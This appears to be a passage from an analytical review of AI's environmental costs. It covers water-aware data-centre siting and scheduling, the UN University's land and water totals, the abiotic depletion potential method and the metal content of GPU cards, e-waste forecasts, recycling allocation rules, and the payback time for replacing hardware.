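Xiao and colleagues recommend Texas, Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota, on the grounds that they have plentiful wind and sun and little water scarcity. But Montana is also on their list of the ten states with the most severe scarcity, and Talukder and colleagues name Texas among the places with substantial seasonal shortages. Xiao and colleagues ranked sites by plain litres per kWh and considered scarcity separately, as an average for each state. A site in Texas could therefore do well on both measures and still be short of water in August.

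Texas would also need 74 to 178 TWh for the servers, while its renewable plants now generate 139 TWh. Combining the best locations, the best cooling and the cleanest grid would cut carbon by 73% and water by 86%, but Xiao and colleagues call this extremely challenging to achieve. Their carbon figures, which work out to about 154 g per kWh, may be too low because the grid model assumes policies such as the clean-energy subsidies of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act.

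### Moving the work instead of the building

Once the data centres exist, operators can still choose where and when to run each job. Jiang and colleagues built a scheduler that makes this choice to reduce carbon and water together. They tested it on 175 servers in Zurich, Milan, Spain, Oregon and Mumbai, with more than 230,000 jobs arriving in a pattern taken from ten days of Google's records. Of the five locations, Zurich has the lowest carbon and the highest water use per kWh. Mumbai has carbon-heavy power that needs relatively little water, but water is scarce in the region.

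For each job, the scheduler looks for the region with the lowest score:

score = 0.5 × (carbon ÷ carbon in the worst region) + 0.5 × (water ÷ water in the worst region)

The scheduler cut carbon by about 21% and water by about 14% compared with running every job where the user submitted it. The water figure includes a scarcity factor. Jiang and colleagues also calculated one schedule that minimised only carbon and another that minimised only water, both idealised by assuming that future grid conditions were known. The combined scheduler came close to both, emitting 6.62% more carbon than the carbon-only schedule and using 4.77% more water than the water-only one.

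The scheduler's even weights are not fully neutral, because it uses the internal normalisation described earlier. Adding a region with an even higher water footprint would shrink the water differences among the others and tilt the choice towards carbon. Jiang and colleagues also apply the scarcity factor for the data centre's region to the water consumed by the power plants that supply it. Talukder and colleagues criticise this because the plants may be far away.

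Talukder and colleagues simulated 10 MW of computing work in the five largest American markets, with demand following the pattern of Google searches in 2023. When jobs could move between sites, minimising unweighted litres often saved a little water but increased scarcity-weighted water use, because jobs moved to sites with low water consumption in areas of high water stress. Minimising scarcity-weighted water and carbon together cut each by up to 25%. They assumed perfect knowledge of the weather and the grid, so these savings are upper limits.

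Both schedulers need spare servers in the right places. In Jiang and colleagues' study, servers were busy only about 15% of the time, which left plenty of room to move jobs. A company that trains models keeps its cards running almost constantly and has much less room. If it bought extra cards to leave some idle during dry months, it would save water but raise the mineral depletion per job.

### The United Nations University report and land

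Assessments of AI rarely include land, but *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a June report from the United Nations University's water institute, does. It multiplies data centres' electricity use by the world's average carbon, water and land footprints per kWh. Its totals imply about 0.42 kg of CO2 equivalent, 9.9 litres of water and 0.015 m² of land per kWh. The land includes power plants, reservoirs and the areas that supply fuel.

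| | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 448 TWh | 945 TWh |
| Carbon | 189 million tonnes | 399 million tonnes |
| Water | 4.5 trillion litres | 9.3 trillion litres |
| Land | 6,900 km² | over 14,500 km² |

These figures cover all data centres, although the headline of UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), a UN press article about the report, mentions only AI. If AI's share of data centres' electricity use rises from about 20% to 40%, as Aczel and colleagues assume, AI would account for 378 TWh of electricity, 3.7 trillion litres of water and about 5,700 km² of land in 2030.

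The 9.3 trillion litres has been compared with the basic domestic needs of the 1.3 billion people in Sub-Saharan Africa, at about 20 litres per person per day, a bare minimum. At 150 litres a day, the same volume would supply about 170 million people. The comparison conveys the scale, but most of the water evaporates elsewhere, so saving it would not supply people in Sub-Saharan Africa.

The totals are rough. The projection uses the same footprints per kWh for 2030 as for 2025, so it leaves out any savings from a cleaner grid. A world average is also a poor match for data centres, because nearly half of them are in the United States, where electricity needs at least 43% less water per kWh than the average. Xiao and colleagues' results imply about 3.5 litres per kWh at American power plants, roughly a third of the world figure. If half of the electricity were American and the rest average,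 the water total would fall by a fifth to a third.

The comparison of countries is more informative than the totals. The table gives each grid's footprint per kWh relative to the world average.

| Grid | Carbon | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 77% lower | 191% higher | nearly three times as much |
| Sweden | about 90% lower | about 110% higher | two to four times as much |
| United States | 18% lower | at least 43% lower | a fraction |
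| Hong Kong | 43% higher | at least 43% lower | a fraction |

A company that moved its servers from Hong Kong to Brazil would cut its carbon by more than 80%, but use several times as much water and land. Replacing coal with biomass cuts carbon by 72% on average, but multiplies the water footprint by more than 30 and the land footprint by 100.

Aczel and colleagues leave out the water that data centres use for their own cooling, the mining of minerals and the disposal of hardware. On-site cooling is 29% of the water in Xiao and colleagues' American projection, so that omission is substantial. Aczel and colleagues also don't weight water for scarcity, so a litre from a Swedish reservoir counts the same as one from a reservoir in a desert. Their land figure likewise counts a square kilometre of wind farm, where a farmer can still grow crops between the turbines, the same as a square kilometre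 of flooded valley. The EF method's land category avoids this by measuring soil quality.

### Data that would settle siting disputes

Disputes about new data centres often focus on forecasts, which can be badly wrong. Microsoft's complex at Middenmeer in the Netherlands used about 84 million litres of water in 2021, according to Aczel and colleagues, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million. Local farmers have opposed its water use ever since.

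Researchers have had to fill similar gaps with assumptions. Xiao and colleagues did not know how AI data centres are cooled, so they took the average of the best and worst practice in each state. Mistral AI's water total for Large 2 has the same kind of gap, since it comes without locations. Four records for each site would replace most of the guesswork:

- hourly electricity use, for the computing equipment and for the whole site;
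- hourly withdrawals and discharges, measured with meters;
- the source of the water, such as a drinking-water supply, a river, an aquifer or treated wastewater;
- the power plants that supply the site, with the water each one consumes.

Hourly figures matter because demands for water tend to peak together. On a hot afternoon, a site evaporates the most water, households use the most, and the grid may be running its most water-intensive power plants. A utility has to meet that peak, and a yearly total doesn't show whether it can. With the same records, residents could multiply each month's consumption by that month's scarcity factor, and the operator could calculate how much switching to dry cooling would increase carbon emissions.

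The last item on the list is the hardest to obtain, since electricity from many plants mixes in the grid and nobody can trace it to one customer. Talukder and colleagues used averages for 27 regions instead, which is a reasonable substitute if utilities publish each plant's water use. Regulators would still have to choose a rule for dividing a reservoir's evaporation among the farmers, towns and data centres that depend on it, because no meter can measure each one's share.

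## What the mineral and e-waste figures measure

A mineral depletion figure depends on a model, as a scarcity-weighted litre of water does. An e-waste figure is just a weight and a poor guide to harm. Luna Carmeno and colleagues found that studies of AI's environmental impacts rarely consider material use, so readers have little to compare either figure with.

### The depletion formula

Figures in kilograms of antimony equivalent use abiotic depletion potential (ADP), a method that researchers at Leiden University first published in 1995. "Abiotic" means non-living. Each metal has a factor, which van Oers and Guinée (2016), in *The Abiotic Depletion Potential*, define like this:

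factor = (E ÷ R²) ÷ (E of antimony ÷ R of antimony²)

E is the mass of the metal that the world extracts in a year, and R is the mass of the reserve. R is squared because E ÷ R² is the product of two fractions. E ÷ R is the share of the reserve that the world uses up in a year, and 1 ÷ R is the share that one kilogram represents. A kilogram therefore counts for more when the reserve is small and when the world is using it up quickly.

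Antimony, a metal used in flame retardants, is the reference only because it came first alphabetically among the elements with complete data. Choosing another reference would change every factor by the same proportion.

The 2002 factors for gold (52) and copper (0.00137), from *Abiotic resource depletion in LCA*, show how the formula works. The world extracted 48 times as much antimony as gold in 1999, and the published factors imply that the Earth's crust holds about 50 times as much. For copper, extraction was 103 times that of antimony, and the crust holds about 275 times as much:

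- gold: (1 ÷ 48) × 50² = 52
- copper: 103 ÷ 275² = 0.00137 (after rounding)

A gram of gold therefore counts as 52 g of antimony equivalent and a kilogram of copper as 1.37 g, so on this measure using a gram of gold causes as much depletion as using 38 kg of copper.

### Which reserves to count

R can be the ultimate reserve, which is all of the metal in the crust, including traces in ordinary rock. It can also be the economic reserve, which is the part that mining companies could extract at a profit today, or the reserve base, which adds deposits that may become profitable later.

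| Reserve | Gold factor | Copper factor | Copper that counts as much as 1 g of gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimate reserve | 52 | 0.00137 | 38 kg |
| Reserve base | 36 | 0.00250 | 14 kg |
| Economic reserve | 39.9 | 0.00394 | 10 kg |

Some factors change far more. Germanium, a semiconductor material, has a factor of 0.00000065 with ultimate reserves and about 10,400 with economic ones, because it is fairly common in rock but companies count very little of it as minable. Switching from ultimate to economic reserves raises germanium's share of the world's total depletion from almost nothing to 24% and lowers gold's from 37% to 4%.

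The effect on AI hardware is just as large. *From FLOPs to Footprints* (Falk, Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) lists the grams of 32 elements in an Nvidia A100. Multiplying each mass by its 2002 factor gives the shares below.

| Element | Mass in one card | Share of depletion, ultimate reserves | Share of depletion, economic reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 0.043 g | 40% | 1% |
| Copper | 1,374 g | 34% | 4% |
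| Silver | 0.55 g | 12% | 3% |
| Tin | 20 g | 6% | 1% |
| Bismuth | 2.8 g | 2% | 23% |
| Thallium | 0.023 g | under 0.1% | 65% |

Based on ultimate reserves, the card scores 5.5 g of antimony equivalent. *More than Carbon*, by Falk and colleagues, implies a similar figure in its GPT-4 results, about 6.1 g for making one card. The list also explains most of the heatsink's high score, because the copper block contains about 30 mg of gold and 0.4 g of silver.

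With economic reserves the card scores 132 g. The two totals are in different units, because the antimony reference changes too, but the card's share of the world's depletion roughly triples. To lower the score, a designer would cut gold and copper in the first case, and thallium and bismuth in the second. Both answers depend on trace amounts of metal, and a 10 mg error in measuring the thallium would change the economic-reserve score by more than a quarter.

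Van Oers and Guinée prefer ultimate reserves because economic reserves, though well documented, change with prices and technology. If the copper price rises, companies reclassify low-grade ore as reserve, and copper's factor falls even though the ground holds no more copper. The US Geological Survey also stopped publishing figures for the reserve base in 2010.

The weakness of ultimate reserves is that nobody will ever mine most of them. Assessors want the amount that people will eventually be able to extract, which nobody can know. Using the whole crust instead assumes that the extractable share is the same for every metal, which van Oers and Guinée admit is wrong. They recommend that assessors repeat the calculation with other reserves, but AI assessments rarely do. The official data sheet for construction product declarations, ECO Platform's *Abiotic depletion potential*, also uses ultimate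 reserves and describes the results as independent of time.

### What the antimony figure leaves out

ADP covers the loss of metal from the ground and nothing else. Three omissions matter for AI hardware:

- **Supply risk.** Gallium, which goes into fast and power-handling chips, has a factor of 0.00000015. China restricted gallium exports in 2023, and the factor stayed the same.
- **Mining conditions.** A kilogram of cobalt counts the same whether it comes from a mechanised mine or from people digging by hand.
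- **Mine pollution.** Acid drainage and toxic dust have no effect on ADP, because an LCA counts them under acidification and toxicity.

Leaving pollution out of the depletion factor is deliberate and sensible, because including it would count it twice. Van Oers and Guinée also defend leaving out supply risk. Criticality, meaning that a material is both scarce and essential to society, depends on politics, the date and who is asking, so they would assess it separately. *Abiotic raw-materials in life cycle impact assessments* (Drielsma, Allington and colleagues, 2016) describes a workshop where geologists and LCA specialists came close to the same view. Most participants thought resource availability belonged in a wider sustainability assessment that also covers economic and social questions.

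Some critics go further and call depletion an economic problem that does not belong in an environmental assessment. They argue that future generations lose the use of a metal, but no ecosystem suffers from its absence. Van Oers and Guinée treat depletion as an environmental problem in its own right, but accept that others disagree. An assessor who agrees with the critics would leave out depletion and still count the pollution from mining.

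### Rival measures

The closest alternative to ADP is the crustal scarcity indicator, which Swedish researchers proposed in 2020. It uses only the concentration of each element in the crust, not how fast people extract it. If it used the reserve estimates behind ADP's 2002 factors, a gram of gold would count as much as about 14 kg of copper, instead of 38 kg under ADP. The indicator is more stable than ADP because a mining boom can't change it, but it gives a metal that nobody uses the same weight as an equally rare one in heavy demand.

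Surplus ore methods estimate how much extra ore will have to be mined in the future because of the metal extracted today. Companies tend to dig the richest deposits first, so each tonne extracted leaves poorer ore for later. If the copper content of ore falls from 1% to 0.8%, a tonne of copper takes 125 tonnes of ore instead of 100, and the extra 25 tonnes is counted as an impact of today's use. This is easier to picture than antimony equivalents and connects depletion to future mining, but it requires forecasts of ore quality over many decades, and past data are a weak basis for them.

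Criticality lists sort materials into critical and not critical. The European Union's 2023 list includes gallium, germanium, tantalum and copper but leaves out gold, the largest contributor to the A100's score when that score is calculated using ultimate reserves. Such a list is useful to a government worried about chip supplies, but it can't help compare two servers that both contain copper, because it doesn't include quantities.

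Mass in kilograms is the simplest measure and needs no model. But by mass, 1,374 g of copper makes up over 90% of an A100, and 43 mg of gold is too little to affect the total. Reporting the mass of each element separately avoids this problem and lets readers apply the factors they prefer.

### The kilograms behind a training run

Falk and colleagues do this for the training of large models. *From FLOPs to Footprints* converts the floating-point operations of a training run into metal in four steps. For GPT-4, the calculation runs as follows:

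1. Estimate the operations as 6 × active parameters × training tokens. With 222 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, that gives 1.73 × 10^25.
2. Divide by what one A100 can do in its lifetime. At 312 trillion operations per second, a card manages 9.8 × 10^21 a year.
3. Divide by the share of peak speed that training really achieves, usually 20 to 60%.
4. Multiply the number of cards by the grams of each element in one card.

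The result ranges from 1,174 cards, at 50% of peak speed and a three-year life, to 8,800 cards, at 20% of peak speed and a one-year life. At 35% and three years, it is 1,676 cards. *More than Carbon*, by Falk and colleagues, starts from GPU-hours instead, and its inputs imply about 2,170 cards. The two estimates are close enough to make the order of magnitude believable, but both depend on leaked figures because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4's size. Other guesses about its design would change the number of operations up to 26-fold.

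The study's best-known figure is seven tonnes of toxic elements, based on 5,029 cards and assuming 35% of peak speed and a one-year life. Copper makes up almost 99% of it. Nickel, chromium, zinc, lead and the other metals on the study's toxic list come to about 95 kg, including 3.3 kg of lead. Including copper is defensible because it can poison rivers near mines and smelters. But a tonne of copper in a heatsink is less dangerous than a tonne of lead or arsenic, and the total counts them equally by mass. The toxicity categories of an LCA are uncertain, but they are designed to estimate how much of each metal escapes and what harm it does.

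The element list gives the mass of each element, which recyclers and health agencies can use in their own calculations. An antimony total doesn't provide those masses. *More than Carbon* puts the result for GPT-4 at 18.5 kg of antimony equivalent. A recycler could not work out from that total that the cards hold about three tonnes of copper and only about 90 g of gold, and a health agency could not work out how much beryllium they contain.

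The masses also understate how much material is mined, because they exclude waste rock and metal lost in refining and manufacturing. Copper ore contains 1 to 2% copper, so the copper in one card came from roughly 70 to 140 kg of ore. The study covers only the graphics cards, which are a small part of a server's weight. Eight A100 cards weigh 12 kg, while Nvidia's DGX H100, a server with eight cards, weighs about 130 kg.

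Even so, training individual models uses little metal compared with world production. Under the least favourable assumptions, training the nine models in the study would use up 13,315 cards, which contain 20 tonnes of material in total. E-waste forecasts are attempts to estimate what happens to the whole fleet of AI servers, not only the cards used to train individual models.

### What a kilogram of e-waste measures

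E-waste totals measure the weight of discarded equipment. A kilogram of steel casing counts the same as a kilogram of circuit board, although the board contains lead and precious metals and the casing is harmless scrap. The total is more useful when reported with the mass of hazardous substances in the equipment and the share sent to formal recyclers.

The United Nations' Global E-waste Monitor reports that the world generated 62 million tonnes of e-waste in 2022, of which 22.3% was documented as formally collected and recycled. The rest went to landfills, incinerators, informal workshops or dealers who keep no records. The percentage covers all e-waste, including toasters and televisions, so it may understate the recycling rate for data centres, where a single owner retires thousands of identical machines at once. Operators could settle this by publishing the weight of equipment they send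 to certified recyclers.

Formal recycling recovers only some of the materials in a device. Smelters that process circuit boards mainly recover copper and precious metals and lose much of the tantalum and gallium. A server could therefore count as fully recycled even though several of its scarcer metals end up in slag.

### Forecasts for generative AI

*E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (Wang and colleagues, *Nature Computational Science*, 2024) was the first paper to forecast e-waste from generative AI. It started from the computing the technology would need and calculated how much hardware operators would buy and discard. Its four scenarios range from specialised uses to very wide adoption. The publisher's press release, carried by Scimex as *Generative AI could create 1,000 times more e-waste by 2030*, gives a total of 1.2 to 5.0 million tonnes for 2020 to 2030.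 The yearly amount could grow from 2,600 tonnes in 2023 to 2.5 million tonnes, according to IET's *Generative AI technology is creating a growing e-waste problem, study warns*.

The yearly figure of 2.5 million tonnes is for the last year of the scenario with the widest adoption. It is half of that scenario's total for the decade, so the forecast depends heavily on that year. That amount would be about 4% of the e-waste the world produced in 2022.

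The e-waste count includes processors, storage and power supply systems. Science Media Centre Spain's *Generative AI expansion could create up to five million tonnes of e-waste* quotes Shaolei Ren, a computer engineer at the University of California, Riverside, who considered the method valid and the data the best publicly available. Asaf Tzachor, a co-author of the study, told Physics World in *Generative AI has an electronic waste problem, researchers warn* that limits on chip imports and rapid replacement of servers could add to the waste. A country that cannot buy the newest chips needs more of the older ones for the same work. Wang and colleagues estimate that reuse, repair and recycling could cut the waste by 16 to 86%.

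Newer server counts suggest much less waste. Green IT forecasts that the number of AI servers will grow from 1.13 million in 2025 to 7.6 million in 2030, or 46% a year. If purchases grow at the same rate and servers last three years, operators will buy about 1.1 million servers in 2027 and discard them in 2030. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Basis | Life of a server | Weight per server | E-waste in 2030 |
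|---|---|---|---|
| Green IT's server count | 2 years | 130 kg | 215,000 tonnes |
| Green IT's server count | 3 years | 130 kg | 147,000 tonnes |
| Green IT's server count | 5 years | 130 kg | 69,000 tonnes |
| Green IT's server count, with storage, network and power equipment | 3 years | 260 kg (assumed) | 294,000 tonnes |
| Wang and colleagues, widest adoption | – | – | 2,500,000 tonnes |

Different assumptions about server lifetime or weight can each change the estimate two- or threefold, but neither accounts for the whole gap. At 130 kg per server, 2.5 million tonnes would mean discarding about 19 million servers in one year. Those servers would contain 154 million GPUs, two and a half times as many as Green IT expects to be running in 2030.

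The estimates therefore disagree mainly because they assume different numbers of servers. Wang and colleagues derived theirs from demand for computing, which can grow as fast as a scenario allows, while Green IT used GPU sales, which are limited by what chip factories can produce. A sales-based count is the safer guide for the next few years, so planners should treat 2.5 million tonnes as an upper extreme. However, Green IT's count leaves out AI chips that aren't GPUs, such as Google's TPUs.

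### Who carries the burden of recycled metal

When a recycler recovers copper from a scrapped server and a cable maker buys it, an assessor has to decide whether the impacts of the original mining count toward the server or the cable. LCA has several rules for this, and the choice of rule can reverse the result.

The cut-off rule assigns each product the impacts of the material bought to make it. If copper from a server is recycled into a cable, the server is assigned the mining impacts and the cable none of them. The end-of-life credit rule subtracts the impacts of the mining that recycling avoids from the server's total and assigns them to the cable instead.

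The European Commission's Environmental Footprint method divides the burden with its circular footprint formula. Leaving out energy recovery and losses of quality, it is:

impact = (1 − R1) × V + R1 × (A × C + (1 − A) × V) + (1 − A) × R2 × (C − V) + (1 − R2) × D

V is the impact of a kilogram of new material, C is the impact of a recycled kilogram, and D is the impact of disposal. R1 is the share of recycled material in the product, and R2 is the share that recyclers recover at the end of the product's life. A divides the burden between the two products, and the Commission sets it at 0.2 for metals.

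Suppose a heatsink contains 1 kg of newly mined copper, and a recycler recovers all of it for a cable that nobody recycles. The kilogram of new copper counts as 1.37 g of antimony equivalent, and the recycled copper counts as zero because it needs no new ore.

| Rule | Heatsink | Cable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off | 1.37 g | 0 g | 1.37 g |
| End-of-life credit | 0 g | 1.37 g | 1.37 g |
| EU formula, A = 0.2 | 0.27 g | 1.10 g | 1.37 g |

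The total stays the same, but cut-off rewards a manufacturer for buying recycled metal, while the credit rewards one for making products that recyclers can take apart. The Commission leans towards the credit for metals because demand for scrap already exceeds supply, so a company that buys more recycled copper mostly takes it from another buyer.

The credit is less reliable for AI hardware because it counts recycling that may happen years later or not at all. At the worldwide recycling rate of 22.3%, the heatsink would score 1.06 g with the credit and 1.13 g with the EU formula, not far below the 1.37 g under cut-off. A manufacturer that assumed full recovery would claim a saving the evidence does not support.

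In *More than Carbon*, Falk and colleagues used the cut-off method and gave the A100 no credit for recovered metal. This cautious choice keeps uncertain recycling rates out of the mining figures, but it can't correct the disposal figures. The study used the same disposal model for France and Iowa, and its databases cover only legal treatment.

For GPT-4, disposal accounted for less than 2% of most impacts. If all e-waste without recycling records were informally dumped or burned, and this released ten times as much toxic pollution as legal treatment, the disposal impact would be eight times as high. A 2% share would become 14%, and disposal's share of one card's freshwater ecotoxicity would rise from 35% to about 80%. Both assumptions are rough and probably too pessimistic for data centres, but they show how much a small share can grow when the data leave out most of the waste.

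### Counting the same metal twice

An assessment counts the copper in a heatsink at extraction and again at disposal. Within a single LCA this is not double counting, because extraction adds to depletion, while disposal adds to toxicity if the metal escapes.

Adding the mass of extracted minerals to the mass of e-waste counts the same material twice. The seven tonnes in *From FLOPs to Footprints* are extracted and later discarded, so adding extraction to disposal would give fourteen. A combined score also double counts if it includes e-waste in kilograms alongside minerals and toxicity.

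Mixing the recycling rules causes a less obvious error. If the server maker uses cut-off and the cable maker uses the credit rule, both count the 1.37 g, so the copper is counted twice. If they swap rules, the mining appears in neither assessment. A ministry that collects footprints from many suppliers should therefore require them all to use the same rule.

Van Oers and Guinée discuss a more thorough solution, which is to count metal when people lose it instead of when they mine it. Copper in a working server is still available, so on this view moving it from the ground into a machine depletes nothing. Depletion happens when the metal ends up in landfills, rivers or slag, spread too thinly for anyone to recover. Each kilogram would then count only once, and recycling would need no credit because recycled metal isn't lost.

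The full version of this method needs estimates of how much metal the world's buildings and machines contain and how much of it is lost each year. No usable factors existed for it when van Oers and Guinée wrote. A simpler version applies the existing factors to the amount extracted minus the amount recycled. At a recycling rate of 22.3%, recyclers would recover 306 g of the 1,374 g of copper in an A100 and 1,068 g would be lost, which would lower the copper's score from 1.88 g to 1.46 g of antimony equivalent.

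Assessors can prevent most double counting now by publishing a balance for each metal: the mass that went into the equipment, the mass still in use, the mass recycled and the mass lost. The last three should add up to the first. Assessors then apply depletion factors to only one line of the balance, either the metal that went in or the metal lost, and report the kilograms of e-waste separately alongside the score.

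## Whether to replace hardware early or keep it

An operator whose servers still work has to choose between impacts. A newer chip does the same computing on less electricity, but replacing the old one adds mining, manufacturing and waste. The usual test is how long the new device takes to make up for its own footprint:

payback time in years = embodied impact of the new device ÷ yearly saving in the use phase

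Replacement lowers an impact only if the new device stays in service longer than its break-even time. Assessors have to calculate this time separately for each impact, because the results can differ by decades.

### Payback for carbon and for minerals

Suppose an old card draws 400 watts all year, or 3,504 kWh, and a new one does the same work on half of that. Assume the new card has the A100's footprint as given by Lees-Perasso and colleagues, 142 kg of CO2 equivalent and 6.05 g of antimony equivalent. In their data, each kWh of French electricity emits 108 g of CO2 equivalent and depletes 0.10 mg of antimony equivalent. The GPT-4 results of Falk and colleagues imply about 410 g and 0.23 mg per kWh for Iowa's fossil-heavy grid.

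| | French grid | Iowa grid |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon saved per year | 190 kg | 720 kg |
| Carbon payback | 9 months | 10 weeks |
| Minerals saved per year | 0.18 g | 0.41 g |
| Mineral payback | 33 years | 15 years |

The operator should replace the card in both places to reduce carbon emissions, but keep it in both to reduce mineral use, since few data centres would run a new card for the 15 years needed to offset its minerals. Other impacts are also split. In France, the new card would offset its fine-particle emissions in about three months and its scarcity-weighted water use in two years, but offsetting its cancer-related toxicity would take more than 1,200 years.

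The carbon advice also depends on how clean the grid is. At the 21.7 g per kWh that Léobet and colleagues used for French electricity, the yearly saving falls to 38 kg, and the new card takes 3.7 years to offset the emissions from making it. A card that lasts three years would not offset them. Light use also lengthens the time needed, because a card that works a tenth of the time saves about a tenth as much.

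A new card offsets the impact of making it sooner if it replaces several old ones. To offset its mineral use within three years, a new 400-watt card would have to replace about 6.5 old ones running non-stop in France, or 3.5 in Iowa.

When replacing a card reduces carbon emissions but increases mineral depletion, the better choice depends on how the two impacts are weighted. Over three years on the French grid, replacement saves 428 kg of CO2 equivalent but adds 5.5 g of antimony equivalent. Under the official EF weights, those 5.5 g count as much as about 240 kg of CO2 equivalent, so replacement is better. Under equal weights, they count as much as 650 kg, so keeping the old card is better.

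### Six years of one laboratory server

The example above assumes that the new card halves electricity use. López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) measured the saving instead in *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training*. They connected a wattmeter to a Dell tower server and trained a Vision Transformer, a common image-recognition model, on eight Nvidia cards released between 2015 and 2023. They then modelled 2021 to 2026 for an owner who had bought the server and an RTX 2080 Ti card in 2019.

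The study compares keeping the card, replacing it once with an RTX A6000 in 2021, and then replacing it again with an RTX 5000 Ada in 2024. It considers workloads that stay constant, double every three years, or grow to keep the newest card busy, with the server in Poland, Germany or south-central Sweden. It covers carbon, scarcity-weighted water and minerals.

The table gives the carbon payback implied by their totals for a constant workload, assuming the savings are spread evenly over the years after each purchase. The percentages are the share of time the original card was in use at the start.

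| | Poland | Germany | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| First replacement, 90% use | 1 year | 2 years | 35 years |
| First replacement, 30% use | 3 years | 6 years | over 100 years |
| Second replacement, 90% use | 3 years | 6 years | over 80 years |

The first replacement had a clear net environmental benefit in Poland, but in Germany only for a heavily used card. The second roughly broke even in Poland by the end of 2026, while in Germany the new card would have to run until about 2030 to break even.

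Mineral depletion rose with each hardware purchase, from 84 g of antimony equivalent to 92 g and then 100 g, whatever the country or workload. López-Rauhut and colleagues left out the depletion caused by electricity use because they considered it negligible. That is reasonable, because the French electricity an A100 uses in three years of training accounts for only 1.1 g.

Their water result is less convincing. They conclude that replacement always raises water use overall, because making the hardware uses at least a thousand times as much scarcity-weighted water as running it. For their own experiments, they report 50 litres for 1,169 kWh, or 0.04 litres per kWh. Lees-Perasso and colleagues give about 18 litres per kWh for French electricity, roughly 400 times as much, although the two teams nearly agree on the water needed to make a card (about 70 and 60 m³). Power plants in France evaporate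 about 0.86 litres per kWh before weighting. Even the lowest AWARE factor, 0.1, would bring that down only to about 0.09, so 0.04 looks too low. If running the hardware used 400 times as much water as they report, the first replacement of a busy card would still raise water use in Germany but would lower it in Sweden.

The study is more useful on what owners can do without buying a card:

- **Update the software.** Three settings in PyTorch, the program used for training, together made the server about four times as efficient. An owner in Germany who skipped six years of updates would emit 23 to 35% more carbon.
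- **Switch the server off when idle.** Leaving a lightly used server on raised its total carbon by 64% in Germany.
- **Keep the rest of the machine.** Processors from 2014 to 2020 gave similar efficiency. Buying a whole new server with each card tripled the minerals, from 100 g to 308 g.

Workload had the largest effect. With a constant workload, two replacements saved 1.2 tonnes of CO2 equivalent in Poland. If the owner gave the new cards enough work to run 90% of the time, emissions were 8.9 tonnes higher than with the constant workload. The owner would also get far more training done, so the footprint per image would still fall.

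López-Rauhut and colleagues tested one kind of training on one machine, and they describe their manufacturing figures as order-of-magnitude estimates. Their results provide little evidence about a large language model spread over thousands of cards.

### Newer cards cost more to make

The embodied impact in the formula is also rising. In a July 2026 study of Nvidia workstation cards, Morand and colleagues estimate that the carbon emitted to make one card grew from about 50 kg in 2013 to about 200 kg for recent models. Growth in memory capacity, at around 30% a year, is a major cause. Nvidia's sales of AI cards rose from about 200,000 in the first quarter of 2022 to more than a million a quarter at the end of 2024, and stayed at that level through 2025. Morand and colleagues expect total manufacturing impacts to keep growing even if sales stay flat, because the impact of making a card increases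 with each generation.

The direction of the trend is plausible, but its size is uncertain. The model assumes that every card stores the same amount of memory per square centimetre of silicon, but manufacturers have packed memory more tightly over time. It gives 225 kg for the H100, compared with the 164 kg implied by Nvidia's report, and memory accounts for most of the gap. The model also ignores the extra energy needed to make finer circuits, which would raise the true figure.

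A larger footprint per card does not always mean a longer payback. According to Google's figures for its own chips, embodied carbon per calculation fell threefold between 2020 and 2024. Operators benefit from that fall only if they buy fewer cards for the same work. If they replace cards one for one, at 200 kg per card, the French payback in the first example would rise from 9 to 13 months.

### Lifetime and utilisation

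Falk and colleagues tested how their A100 results depend on the card's lifetime and its utilisation, the share of time it is in use. They varied lifetime from one to four years, against a reference of three, and utilisation from 50 to 85%, against a reference of 100%. Both affect how many useful hours a card's manufacturing impacts are spread over.

Replacing cards after one year raised cancer-related toxicity to about 300% of the reference for both BLOOM and GPT-4, because almost all of it comes from manufacturing. Keeping cards for four years cuts it to about 75%, and running them half the time doubles it. A one-year life would raise carbon much less, by about 6% for GPT-4 and 26% for BLOOM, based on each life cycle stage's share of emissions. A developer in Iowa who looked only at carbon would have little reason to make cards last.

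Falk and colleagues warn that raising utilisation may shorten a card's life. Sustained heat wears out the silicon, which can slow the card down and cause more errors. A card that runs non-stop for two years supplies 17,520 useful hours, the same as one that runs half the time for four. If full use halves a card's life, it therefore does not reduce the mineral use or toxicity per useful hour. Leaving cards idle part of the time may not extend their life, since training heats them to peak temperature whenever it runs.

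### The case for fast replacement

Operators have strong financial reasons to replace hardware early. Electronics360, an electronics trade publication, reports that small efficiency gains can save the largest operators millions of dollars, and that the race to build bigger models makes the newest hardware even more attractive.

Replacing hardware early can also reduce carbon emissions. *Toward Sustainable HPC* (2023) compared computers with three generations of Nvidia cards, the P100, V100 and A100. Nearly every upgrade eventually saved carbon, but how long that took depended heavily on the grid's carbon intensity. *CEO-DC* (2025) estimates that, on grids with medium to high carbon intensity, replacing systems more than four years old could cut their projected emissions by at least 75%.

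Newer chips also let a data centre do more computing without a second building or grid connection. A site with 10 MW for computing that switches to chips with twice the output per kWh does the work of a 20 MW site full of old chips. It still draws 10 MW, so its own electricity use does not fall. The saving in the formula is the electricity that a second site full of old chips would have used, and it exists only if someone would otherwise have built that site.

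### The case for longer and second lives

The case for keeping hardware is strongest on clean grids, because embodied carbon matters more as electricity gets cleaner, as Baeuerle, Bodner and colleagues point out for database servers in *TCO2*. *ReGate* (2025) found that replacing specialised AI chips every four years gave the lowest total carbon when they generated text with the largest Llama 3.1 model. That result assumes a very clean electricity supply of 62 g per kWh and chips in use 60% of the time, so the best interval on a dirtier grid would be shorter.

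*CarbonSim* (2026) reports that older machines often emitted no more carbon in total than newer ones once manufacturing was included, even though they took longer to finish the work. It predicts that this will continue because efficiency gains are shrinking with each generation. But the gains are still large for AI cards. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that the two newest generations were about twice as efficient as the one before.

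An operator can also replace parts on different schedules. *EcoServe* (2025) models replacing the graphics cards every three years and keeping the host server around them (the processors, memory and storage) for nine. Compared with replacing everything every four years, this cut carbon by about 16% over ten years, because the host has 800 kg of embodied carbon and the card only 120 kg.

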